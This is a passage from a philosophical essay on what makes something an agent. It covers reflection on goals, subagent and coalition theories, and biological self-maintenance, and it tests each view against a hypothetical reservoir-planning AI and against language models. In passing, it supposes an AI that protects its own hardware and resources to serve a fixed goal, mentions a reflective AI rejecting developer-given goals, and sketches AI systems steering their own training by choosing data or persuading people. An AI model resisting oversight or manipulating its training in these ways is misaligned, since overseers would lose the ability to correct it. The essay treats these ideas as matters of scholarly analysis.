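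She also judges her ambition by other things she cares about, so the difference may be one of degree. She has several standards that can correct each other, while the planner has one. Watson describes a similar difference between Hume and Plato. For Hume, reason works out how to get what a person already wants, much as decision theory calculates an action's expected value from values that someone has supplied. For Plato, reason also decides what is worth wanting. The planner fits Hume's picture because its reasoning can't help determine whether a full reservoir is worth a flooded valley.

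The planner that protects its goal is therefore neither a wanton nor wholehearted. It lacks a second standard by which to judge that goal. Having several standards makes conflict possible but not inevitable, since the standards may all agree.

### Revising one's own goals

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, cites Frankfurt and makes the ability to revise one's goals a criterion for being a person. He proposes three necessary conditions for personhood. The first is agency, which requires only that a system adapt its behaviour robustly to achieve coherent goals. The second is the ability to attribute mental states to others and communicate with them. The third is self-awareness, which includes the ability to evaluate oneself and change as a result. A planner that never questions its goal could easily meet the first condition but fails the third, so Ward's account supports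 treating reflection as a criterion for personhood but not for agency.

Ward finds some evidence that language models know about their own tendencies. He cites Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky decisions and found that the models could describe this tendency, although nothing in the training data described it. But a model can describe a tendency without judging whether it is a good one. In 2025, Ward knew of no tests for whether an AI system could reflect on its goals and change them. He doesn't know whether reasoning within a conversation would be enough for this, or whether the system would have to keep learning. He also warns that such a system might be harder to control, because it could reject goals its developers gave it.

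A system might also change its stated goals simply because someone pushed it. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, offers a way to distinguish this from real revision, starting with beliefs. In his view, a system needs to do four things:

- keep track of its earlier claims as commitments;
- detect when they conflict with each other or with new evidence;
- care about getting things right;
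- revise a claim because it has turned out to be wrong.

Rousse argues that current language models fail this standard, partly because they often abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects. A system that was committed to its answer would sometimes ask for evidence or refuse to change its mind. An experimenter could test commitment to goals in a similar way, by giving a system good and bad arguments for changing a goal and seeing whether it responds to the quality of the argument or just to her persistence. Passing would be limited evidence, because the system might have learned to imitate people who respond to good arguments.

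The conflicts Rousse has in mind differ from Leontius's. If the planner's records list a dam as sound and a sensor finds a crack in it, the planner has to give up one of the two claims, but it doesn't have two opposed motives. It could therefore meet much of Rousse's standard for beliefs with only one goal. Rousse points out that desires can respond to reasons too. A woman who wants to learn the drums because she thinks it worthwhile may lose that desire if she stops thinking so, whereas thirst doesn't depend on such a judgement.

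Rousse connects these abilities with being answerable to others for what one thinks and does, and stresses that people don't use them all the time. He accepts that a cat that comes running at the sound of a tin opener has a simpler kind of agency without them.

### Whether agency has an aim of its own

In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), the philosopher David Velleman tries to explain what gives a person's side in a conflict its authority without adding a further level of desire. He looks for a motive that an agent can't disown. A woman can step back from a craving, or from a second-order desire, and ask whether she has good reason to act on it. But she can't step back in this way from her desire to act for reasons, because that same desire would be moving her to look for a reason to reject it. Velleman concludes that when this desire supports one side of a conflict, the woman herself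 has taken that side.

Velleman later argued that action has a constitutive aim, which is an aim that something must have to be an action at all. He compares this to the way belief aims at truth. In much of his work the aim is self-understanding, so agents tend to do what makes sense to them. His example is someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly can't remember why, and stops. The aim can operate without the agent thinking about it. For Korsgaard, the corresponding aim is to constitute oneself as a unified agent. Both philosophers hope to show that some standards apply to all agents because all agents share this kind of aim.

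David Enoch argued in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that this can't work. Even if all agents have such an aim, someone could say she is happy to be a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent but lacks the aim, and ask why she should want to be an agent instead. A person who moves chess pieces around with no interest in checkmate may not be playing chess, but that gives her no reason to start trying to win.

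Defenders reply that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already trying to act for reasons. Enoch responded in 2011 that being unable to escape an activity doesn't give someone a reason to do it well. He seems right, since a prisoner forced to play chess may have no reason to care about winning. But his argument is about whether the aim gives agents reasons, so Velleman could still be right that all agents have it.

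The planner could be a real shmagent. The reply that agency is inescapable works against a person who asks why she should be an agent, but the planner might never ask. It might predict its own actions and explain them to contractors, but only because doing so would bring in more water. This could affect how people argue with it. Someone with Velleman's aim may abandon a plan when she realises that it makes no sense to her, even if she has no better one, whereas the planner would abandon a plan only if it expected to store more water without it.

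## The view that agents are coalitions of bargaining parts

Plato thought that a soul works well when its best part rules the rest. Some recent theories also divide an agent into parts, but none of the parts rules. They describe the agent as a coalition of smaller agents, each with its own aims, and explain what it does by the settlement its parts have reached. Several of their supporters think the same pattern holds at every scale, from the cells in a body to the departments in a company. On this view, inner conflict is normal in an agent, and the reservoir planner's lack of it needs explaining.

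### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the best-known version of this view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In one of his main examples, a child builds a tower of blocks. A mental process he calls Builder switches on simpler processes that find a block, pick it up and put it on the tower, and these switch on still simpler ones. A rival process, Wrecker, works towards knocking the tower down. Both belong to a larger process called Play, which competes with others such as Eat and Sleep.

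These conflicts mostly end without a bargain. Minsky proposed a "principle of non-compromise": the longer a process's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that process becomes against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked, Play weakens, Eat takes over, and the child leaves the blocks and asks for lunch.

Minsky held that the smallest parts do jobs so simple that they need no mind. Any theory in which agents are made of smaller agents needs a stopping point like this, because otherwise those agents would contain smaller ones still, without end. The simplest agents must have parts that aren't agents, so something other than bargaining must make them agents. The coalition view is therefore more convincing as an account of how complex agents work than as a criterion that every agent must meet.

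### Where the parts might come from

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), tries to explain how learning could produce such parts. Suppose a toddler sees a carton of juice, grabs it and tastes sugar. The reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to the grab, but mainly for situations like that one. After many repetitions the toddler has a "shard", a piece of learned decision-making that becomes active in certain situations and pushes towards certain results. Other rewards produce other shards, such as one for staying near a parent. The toddler's next action depends on which shards are active and how strongly each one pushes. If this is right, training a system on a single reward need not give it a single goal.

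*Selection processes for subagents* makes a similar point about evolution. Natural selection improves organisms through imperfect local steps, and human preferences suggest that it didn't produce a simple maximiser of surviving genes. People may behave more like a collection of agents with different objectives. But neither argument shows that the parts bargain, since a part could be something like a learned tendency to grab juice, which can't negotiate.

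*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* (2026) describes how such parts might struggle for influence. In its example, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member. He thinks of the first preference mainly when shopping and the second mainly when visiting home, so they rarely conflict. Then his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference loses, Bob feels guilty, and the guilt keeps that preference in his thoughts until he makes up for it, perhaps by giving money to an animal charity or being especially grateful to his parents. The post calls a preference's tendency to come to mind its "salience" and treats salience as a source of power over other preferences. Because this struggle resembles politics, the post describes the preferences as subagents and not just as settings that circumstances switch on.

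However, Bob's guilt could be explained more simply as a reminder of an unmet commitment. A diary also keeps a commitment in view until somebody deals with it, without its entries competing for power. The post proposes a model and reports no experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

A reader's comment on the post adds an asymmetry between short-sighted and far-sighted motives. Someone with a hangover has a motive to work that gives her a reason to prevent the next party, but her motive to drink concerns only tonight, so it gives her no reason to protect tomorrow's drinking. People still go on partying for years, though one might expect the far-sighted motive to win. The commenter suggests that advertising and friends keep reviving the motive to drink, and that people may build partying into their idea of who they are, which makes that motive far-sighted too.

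### Agents inside agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of humans and AI, applies the idea beyond single minds. In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, he asks when a collection of agents is itself an agent. He has no full answer, but uses Dennett's intentional stance as a working test. Shoppers in a mall are easier to predict one by one, while a corporation is often easier to predict as a single thing with goals and a strategy. Kulveit studies systems in which the stance is useful at two levels at once. The larger agent need not be the more powerful one, as with a university's tea appreciation society, which is an agent made of students but has little power.

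Jan Kulveit argues in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan, that existing mathematics deals poorly with conflict between a whole and its parts. Game theory describes agents at the same level, such as two firms or two countries. If a cult's members have come to want exactly what the cult wants, a model based on preferences will show no conflict, although the members seem to have lost some of their agency to the cult. Cancer is the opposite failure, in which some cells stop cooperating with the body.

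Social choice theory, which studies voting, describes how members' preferences produce a group decision. But a decision isn't an agent, so Kulveit finds it hard to use the theory to describe a company that wants its employees to be more loyal. He wants a theory that represents the whole and its parts as the same type of object, each with goals and beliefs. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when people knew a lot about war and board games but had no common mathematics for them.

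A commenter on Kulveit's dialogue doubts that the theory is worth having. The commenter writes that the idea of a mind made of agents has been popular with computer scientists since Minsky, but less so with neuroscientists, because it mostly doesn't seem to be true. The commenter also expects the first human-level AI systems to have separate components that it wouldn't be useful to describe as agents. This is a fair challenge, because Kulveit's own test counts the parts as agents only if treating them that way improves predictions.

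### Bees, ants and judges

Honeybee swarms pass that test better than most minds do. When a colony splits, thousands of bees hang from a branch while several hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a good hole in a tree returns and dances to show the others where it is. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) gave swarms a choice of two identical nest boxes, marked the scouts at each box with a different colour, and filmed the dances. Other bees gave the dancers "stop signals" by butting them with their heads and beeping briefly. Most of these signals came from scouts that had visited the other box, and a dancer that received enough of them stopped dancing.

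Seeley and colleagues' mathematical model explains why stop signals help. Without them, a swarm can deadlock between two equally good sites. The signals make a small lead for one site grow, because its supporters silence more rivals than the rivals silence in return. Using a later model, Pais and colleagues (2013) found that the same mechanism can keep a swarm undecided between two equally poor sites, which leaves time for a scout to find a better one.

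The scouts conflict and can obstruct each other, but they don't bargain in the strict sense, because no scout gives up part of what she is after in return for something else. They also seem to look for the same things in a nest and differ only in which site they have visited. The swarm does show that conflict among parts can produce a unified whole without anything resembling a human mind. Someone who saw only the final flight would see thousands of bees heading for one tree and no sign of the earlier conflict.

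Ant colonies contain conflicts of interest that are harder to explain by differences in information. Male ants have only one set of chromosomes, so if a queen has mated once, her worker daughters share three quarters of their genes with their sisters, on average, and only a quarter with their brothers. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. Trivers and Hare pointed out in 1976 that natural selection should therefore favour queens that invest equally in both sexes and workers that invest three times as much in females. Sundström, Chapuisat and Keller (1996) found evidence of this conflict in a species of wood ant. Between egg and pupa, the share of males fell in colonies whose queen had mated once but not in colonies whose queen had mated several times, where the workers have less to gain. Workers were probably killing their brothers. The queen has power too, since she can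 limit how many of her eggs are female.

The ants need not intend any of this. The colony is still a single agent by Kulveit's test, because an observer can predict where it will forage without knowing how the ants are related. Even a bacterium can carry something like an opposed part. Some plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome, produce a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote. When the cell divides, a daughter cell that doesn't inherit the plasmid runs out of antidote, and the poison kills it or stunts its growth.

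Courts and committees raise the different problem of how a group can hold consistent views. Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss it at length in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if the contract forbade a certain act and he did it.

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
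| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that the contract forbade the act, that the defendant did it, and that he isn't liable. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting included, can accept every combination of consistent individual views, give all members equal weight, treat all the questions in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

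A court that has to give coherent reasons must therefore relax one of these requirements. It could vote only on the first two questions and derive the third, but it would then find the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have views that aren't just the sum of its members' views, and that such a group can be an agent in its own right. Their argument supports the claim that agents can contain agents. But the judges never bargain, and the court looks like one agent because a procedure keeps its judgements consistent.

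### Ngo's three assumptions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives bargaining a larger role. In *Coalitional agency*, he asks what happens to a system's goals as it becomes more intelligent. The system may keep replacing specific goals with fewer, more general ones until it maximises something very simple. Ngo calls this process systematisation, and thinks that a system's wish to preserve its existing goals might limit this process. But a system can't always preserve a goal, because the goal depends on the concepts used to state it. A medieval believer may want above all for his soul to reach heaven. If he comes to think that souls and heaven don't exist, he has to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture while he is alive.

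Ngo suggests modelling this tension as a negotiation. He makes three assumptions and raises a doubt about each.

He assumes that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests, including their survival. Researchers still disagree about whether whole AI systems understand their situation, and he admits that the claim is more speculative for their parts. But he argues that internal conflicts in humans are hard to describe any other way. He finds the assumption plausible for large parts, such as a broad worldview, and less plausible the smaller the part is.

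Ngo next assumes that the agent also has a higher-level goal of systematising its goals, and that bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they change. One objection is that an AI system may have no control over how its goals change. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical settings to improve its results and doesn't require the network's consent. Ngo answers that future systems might gain influence by choosing or writing their own training data, by controlling which actions they try during training, or by persuading people to train them differently.

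The last assumption is that outside incentives affect how strong each goal's bargaining position is and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but don't dominate the agent's behaviour. Ngo asks what could make an agreement inside one mind binding when nobody outside enforces it. A later version of an agent may find an earlier version's promise foolish and burdensome, and the earlier version was probably not clever enough to predict whether the later one would keep it. He hopes an argument from symmetry might help, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it works. An agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so keeping promises could benefit every version.

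Ngo calls the whole proposal speculative and vague. His best support for it comes from cases outside AI. He says he honours some wishes of his younger selves, which is easy for him now that he has more resources. He also describes the United States as a coalition of states that has balanced states' rights against the benefits of central power since its founding.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

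The standard mathematical account of a rational agent excludes such a coalition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of a single numerical score. *On The Independence Axiom* lists the axioms as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and calls all but independence relatively uncontroversial, though coalitions also give reason to doubt completeness.

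Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that an agent can violate this without being foolish, and that it will then behave like a committee. Four years later, he and a co-author returned to the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, which gives the example of two friends, John and David, who share a pizza. They score the toppings as follows.

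| Topping | John's score | David's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Giving each topping a single score can't describe these choices. If refusing to swap two toppings in either direction meant they had equal scores, anchovy would have to score the same as both mushroom and pepperoni. But pepperoni has to score higher than mushroom, because the pair will swap mushroom for it.

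The pair aren't indifferent between mushroom and anchovy either. An indifferent agent would swap either one for the other plus a penny, but this pair may refuse both swaps. Nobody can exploit them through a cycle of trades, because they only accept swaps that make both of them better off.

The construction also works in reverse. For any finite list of options and any preferences that never go round in a circle, one can give each option several scores so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first scores higher on every one. Each score then represents one committee member. *Coalitional Expected Multi‐Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2019) proves a related result for risky options. Any preferences that satisfy independence have a "coalitional" expected-utility representation, even if they are incomplete or circular. Restoring the other axioms narrows this representation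 towards the usual single maximiser.

Like the proof by McGregor and colleagues that every system fits some goal, these results concern how a system can be described, not what it contains. If someone refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy because she has never tasted anchovy, her behaviour can still be represented as that of a committee. Evidence for real subagents must come from elsewhere, such as removing a suspected member and seeing whether its veto disappears.

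### When tossing a coin beats either result

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agency, rejects independence instead. Independence requires that someone's ranking of two options stay the same when an equal chance of some third option is mixed into both. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* defends a kind of agent that, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's agents, sometimes strictly prefers a lottery to every outcome the lottery could produce.

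Suppose a woman has 12 free hours on Saturday. Part of her wants to write and part of her wants to climb, and the cliff is so far away that she can't do both. Writing gives the two parts (12, 0) hours and climbing gives them (0, 12). She could also toss a fair coin to decide, which gives each part an expected 6 hours.

An expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent between writing and climbing must be indifferent to the coin as well. If both outcomes score 12, the coin scores ½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12. A bargainer that multiplies the parts' expected shares gets a different answer:

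- writing: 12 × 0 = 0
- climbing: 0 × 12 = 0
- fair coin: 6 × 6 = 36

The bargainer first works out the value each part can expect from the coin toss, then multiplies those expected values. If it multiplied first, both results of the toss would score 0, and so would the toss itself.

This violates independence. The bargainer is indifferent between writing and climbing, so independence requires it to stay indifferent when each is mixed with a 50% chance of writing. Mixing writing with writing still gives writing, which scores 0, but mixing climbing with writing gives the coin, which scores 36.

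The coin is attractive because it is fair to both parts, and critics of expected utility have long used cases like this. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond made much the same objection to the idea that a society should maximise a sum of individual utilities. A defender of independence can reply that the outcomes are described too crudely. If "climbing after a fair toss" and "climbing because that part always gets its way" count as different outcomes, an ordinary maximiser can value the first more and so prefer the coin too. This reply works, but describing outcomes this finely makes it harder for any behaviour to violate the axiom.

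The coin also raises a more practical problem. If it comes up for writing, the shares become (12, 0) and their product is 0 again, so a bargainer that recalculated would want another toss, and would keep tossing until Saturday was over. To gain anything from the coin, it has to stick to the agreement it made before the toss, but Ngo couldn't explain the basis for this kind of binding agreement.

### Whether the parts would merge

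The strongest reason to doubt that coalitions last is that their members could do better by becoming one agent. *Why Not Subagents?* withdraws Wentworth's original claim for this reason. Suppose John and David start each evening with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they hold mushroom and pepperoni if they hold anchovy. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they keep what they started with. If they sign a contract giving up those vetoes, they still end up with anchovy half the time, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. John's average score rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

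If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the pair can toss a weighted coin to decide whether each concession applies, with the weights chosen so that both still gain. After enough such contracts, they have a complete ranking and act like a single maximiser. Wentworth and his co-author present this as a sketch and name several gaps. John and David must expect the same offers, and they must look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is an odd combination. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents the disagreement using a market. One character argues that competent participants wouldn't pass up certain gains, and the other maintains that groups of agents don't in general act like an agent.

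John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem describes how the merged agent would score outcomes. If every member is an expected-utility maximiser, the group is one too, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's score must be a weighted sum of the members' scores. The members might bargain over the weights, but once they had settled them, the group would trade one member's score against another's at a fixed rate, with no further negotiation.

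With ordinary diminishing returns, a single agent that maximises a weighted sum can share its time quite well. If the woman's writing part has weight 0.6, her climbing part has weight 0.4, and each extra hour is worth as much as the last, a 12-hour day of writing scores 7.2 and a day of climbing 4.8, so she writes every Saturday and never climbs. If the value to each part instead rises with the square root of its total hours, two Saturdays of writing score about 2.9 and one of each scores about 3.5, so she does both.

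Ngo's better reply is that real parties can rarely merge. They can't foresee every situation the merged agent will face, so they can't know how much they would lose under a given set of weights. They also can't see each other's scores. Suppose the sales and safety departments of a company agree to do whatever has the highest total score. Sales reports that a launch in March is worth 40 to it, and safety reports a loss of 30. Safety would do better to report a loss of 50, and sales would then do better to report a gain of 60, so the total would soon stop reflecting what the launch is worth to the two departments.

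The deal is also hard to enforce afterwards. In Ngo's example of a marriage, a couple would act more consistently if one spouse made every decision while giving the other's interests their agreed weight. But the other spouse would be foolish to accept, since nothing would stop the one with all the power from ignoring those interests. People therefore keep some power for themselves, even though this wastes opportunities, and countries put up with the inefficiency of democracy for similar reasons.

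Ngo proposes that parties in this position should bargain over how to make decisions instead of over results. For example, two children can share a cake by having one cut and the other choose. The cutter does best by cutting evenly, so neither child has to trust the other or report honestly how much she likes cake. Other arrangements give each party its own area of responsibility, or let the parties vote.

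This explains well why companies and countries remain coalitions. It explains a single mind or program less well, because the parts may have no secrets from each other and no way to leave. Two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code before merging, although Ngo points out that this helps little if the code is a neural network that neither can interpret. A further question is whether pressure towards consistency would eventually remove bargaining from a capable system.

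### The planner as a settled bargain

Ngo treats a maximiser with one simple goal as a limiting case of a coalition, in which the drive to systematise has an overwhelmingly strong bargaining position. He hopes for a theory in which such maximisers appear only when coalitions break down badly. On this view, the reservoir planner would still be an agent, though an unusual one.

A supporter of the coalition view could also suspect that the planner contains parts that have already reached an agreement. Suppose one part of its software proposes dams, another proposes buying water from upstream, and the planner divides its budget between them at a steady rate. This could be a trade-off that serves the single goal of a full reservoir, or an agreement between two parts with goals of their own, and the planner might make the same purchases for years in either case.

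A planner with one standard and a coalition of bargaining parts should behave differently if the balance of power changes. Engineers could give the part that proposes dams twice as much computing time, without letting its proposals improve. A planner with one standard would divide its budget as before, because each pound still buys the same amount of water. If the system instead began to build more dams than the water justified, that would show that the steady rate had depended on the strength of its parts.

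## The view that agents are living systems that maintain themselves

One tradition in the philosophy of biology holds that an agent must keep acting in order to continue existing, and that its goals come from that need. On this view, a bacterium is an agent because it dies if it fails to find food. The reservoir planner is merely a tool, since it would keep running even if it failed and the reservoir emptied.

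Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turn this idea into a definition. They expect few people to dispute that an agent is a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms. (A norm is any standard by which the system can succeed or fail.) They draw three conditions from this description. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be the source of its activity, and have norms that come from its own continued existence. Of the five cases they compare, only the bacterium meets all three conditions.

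| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the activity? | Follows its own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

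### How a bacterium climbs a sugar gradient

The gut bacterium *E. coli* is about two micrometres long and swims by rotating several thin filaments. When all the filaments turn in one direction, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line for about a second. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction. It can't steer towards sugar, but it can change how long it swims before tumbling again.

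The cell does this by comparing the present with the recent past. A rise in sugar acts on receptors at the cell's surface and makes tumbling less likely. A slower chemical process then returns the receptors to their usual activity, even if the sugar level stays high. Because this process lags by a few seconds, it works as a short memory. If there is more sugar now than a moment ago, the cell is probably heading the right way, and it swims on for longer.

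Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that bacteria make this comparison over time, not between the two ends of the cell. They quickly mixed swimming bacteria into a solution with a different concentration of an attractive chemical. The new concentration was uniform, so there was no difference between the two ends of a cell to detect, yet the bacteria tumbled less after a rise in concentration and more after a fall, until they adapted.

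A small bias in the length of its runs is enough to move a cell up the gradient. Suppose, with made-up round numbers, that a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, and that its runs last 1.2 seconds when it is going up the gradient and 1 second when it is going down. One run each way takes it 24 micrometres up and 20 down, so it gains 4 micrometres in 2.2 seconds, which is nearly its own length every second.

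### The three conditions

A bacterium produces the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Its metabolism builds its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that its metabolism needs. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise this to any network of processes in which each process depends on another, supports another, and would run down if isolated from the rest. By contrast, a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A cell would have a boundary even if nobody drew one, so this condition may avoid the predictive tests' dependence on an observer.

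It is harder to say what makes a system the source of its activity. Supplying the energy isn't necessary, because a gliding bird acts although the wind carries it. Nor does the path of a movement settle the matter, since a diver and someone who falls off the same cliff drop in almost the same way. The diver differs in having changed the terms on which she and her surroundings interact, by jumping. In simplified form:

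change in the system = F(system, surroundings)

change in the surroundings = G(system, surroundings)

change in the terms of their interaction = H(system)

The first two lines are symmetrical because each side affects the other. The third line includes only the system and need hold only at certain times. The bacterium satisfies it when its internal chemistry changes how often it tumbles. But Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as a change in the terms, so the test still depends partly on the observer.

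The condition about norms excludes the tremor, which comes from the person but isn't directed at anything. Norms apply to a bacterium because it can fail to keep itself going, whereas a planet can't fail to follow its orbit. Nobody else has to set the standards that make sugar good for the bacterium and a poison bad for it, because its metabolism would stop without food and a poison would break it down.

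Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose are still attracted to it. The swimming therefore depends on what the receptors detect, not directly on whether the cell is getting nourishment. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and they leave open how to treat a reflex that works independently of the rest of the organism but usually helps it. If such reflexes don't count, the standard example of a minimal agent may not fully qualify. Counting them because they helped the cell's ancestors survive would mean that the norm comes as much from evolution as from the cell.

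### Why the planner fails

The bacterium has no emotions and never reflects on what it is doing, but this view requires neither for agency. The planner has much more of a thin psychology, including a model of the river basin and plans that reach thirty years ahead. But it has nothing at stake, and making it more intelligent would not change that. A low reservoir is bad only by a standard that somebody gave the planner, just as a cold room is bad only by a thermostat's setting. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises an externally fixed function should not be treated as a model of agency.

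Something can maintain itself without being an agent. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) discusses tornadoes, whose swirling pattern helps to sustain them. A tornado can do nothing to survive a change in the weather, whereas a bacterium can swim somewhere else when its surroundings change.

Barandiaran and colleagues treat being alive as sufficient but not necessary for agency. A company could qualify if its sales pay its staff, its staff make the sales, and it changes its prices to avoid bankruptcy. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that this approach, unlike a theory based on intentions, can recognise groups and systems of humans and machines as autonomous agents. The planner and the people who service it might then belong to an agent, even if the planner alone is not one.

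### Language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They argue that a language model doesn't mark itself off from its surroundings, because people build it and keep it running. It isn't clear what the individual would be. The trained network is a fixed set of operations on text, and it makes no difference to the hardware which operations it carries out, or whether it carries out any.

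They also find no norms of the model's own, because nothing it writes puts it at risk and engineers chose which errors its training reduces. They see a sign of this in the fact that a model can often find the mistakes in its answer when asked, but doesn't notice them otherwise.

Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models partly meet the condition of being the source of their activity. A model starts writing only when prompted, but every word it writes becomes part of its next input. If developers give it tools, a lasting memory and instructions to make plans, it can do more to shape what it does next. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "library-that-talks" rather than an autonomous agent, though they criticise people who dismiss such systems as mere statistics.

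Their evidence about mistakes is out of date, because models trained to reason at length now often stop partway through an answer and correct themselves. The main argument still holds, since such a model loses nothing if it leaves the mistake in. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that designers impose the goals from outside, but argues that reinforcement learning captures an important aspect of having norms, because the system's continuing interaction with its environment includes evaluation. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) calls AI systems inspired by agency "agentic" and reserves "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, all of which are biological at present.

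### An optimiser that protects itself

The planner can't fill the reservoir if it is switched off, so it will guard its computers, pay its electricity bill and hire people to replace worn parts. These actions help to maintain the processes that make up the planner, which is all the formal definition means by requiring an agent's activity to be "adaptive". The planner meets this requirement even though it protects itself only in order to fill the reservoir, because the definition includes no condition about motives. The bacterium also meets it without having its own survival in mind.

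Defenders can reply that the planner's parts don't sustain each other as a cell's do. Barandiaran argues that machines depend on people for their design and continued existence, and that their order simply persists. Someone could unplug the planner for a year and restart it, whereas a cell whose metabolism stops will usually fall apart. But biologists routinely freeze bacteria for years and revive them, and many parasites can't live without a host. So being able to stop doesn't seem to rule out being an agent at other times, and depending on others doesn't seem to rule out agency either.

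A better reply is that the planner's norms don't come from its own existence, whereas the bacterium's are supposed to. If the planner worked out that its cooling system uses river water, and that the reservoir would end up slightly fuller if it shut itself down for good in year twenty-nine, it would shut down without hesitation.

### Organisms that act against their own survival

Organisms also give up their lives for other results. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim hundreds of kilometres up a river, spawn and die. A prisoner on hunger strike may refuse food until she dies. If the planner's willingness to end its own existence shows that it isn't an agent, the salmon doesn't seem to be one either. Yet finding a way up a river past rapids and bears looks at least as much like action as swimming towards sugar does.

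The view's defenders have a good answer to the case of the prisoner who refuses to eat. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to come from habits and from the coherence of someone's behaviour, as well as from metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that maintains its identity through what she does. Eating would keep the prisoner's body alive, but by refusing she maintains the identity that matters to her, as someone who has kept her word.

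This answer doesn't fit the salmon, which spawns only once and so has no habit of spawning to maintain. A defender could say that spawning maintains the lineage, much as a bee's fatal sting protects its colony. But then the salmon would be following a norm from outside itself, which was the objection to the planner. The definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time, so the salmon can still count as an agent when it avoids a bear, but this doesn't cover its journey to spawn.

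If norms can come from habits, machines could also qualify as agents, as Barandiaran and colleagues intend. They suggest that robots might one day have self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. A habit weakens without practice, whereas the planner's goal is stored in a file and would be unchanged after ten years of idleness. A second planner could have a goal that fades unless the planner regularly acts on it. It would make the same purchases for the same reasons, but it would have to keep acting to remain the kind of system it is. It is hard to see why this fragility should turn a tool into an agent. Fragility may matter to whether anything can be good or bad for a system, but that is a different question from whether the system acts.

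### Levin's cognitive light cones

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin compares agents by the region of space and time within which they can take measurements and try to change things, rather than testing whether they maintain themselves. This region, which he calls a system's "cognitive light cone", includes how far back the system remembers and how far ahead it anticipates. He places evolved and engineered systems on the same chart.

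A bacterium that compares sugar levels over a few seconds has a tiny cone. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), Levin notes that humans can pursue planet-scale goals whose endpoints may lie beyond their own lifetimes. The planner's cone covers a river basin and thirty years, so the planner ranks far above the bacterium, which reverses Barandiaran and colleagues' result.

Levin also counts cells and tissues as agents. A single cell regulates its own chemistry, while a tissue can restore the shape of a whole organ. In an experiment published in 2017, Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut the heads and tails off flatworms, which can regrow a complete body from a fragment. They soaked the middle pieces in a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals, then moved the pieces to plain water. About a quarter grew a head at each end, and most of the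 others grew into normal-looking worms. When the researchers cut these normal-looking worms again, with no further treatment, about a quarter of the new pieces also grew two heads.

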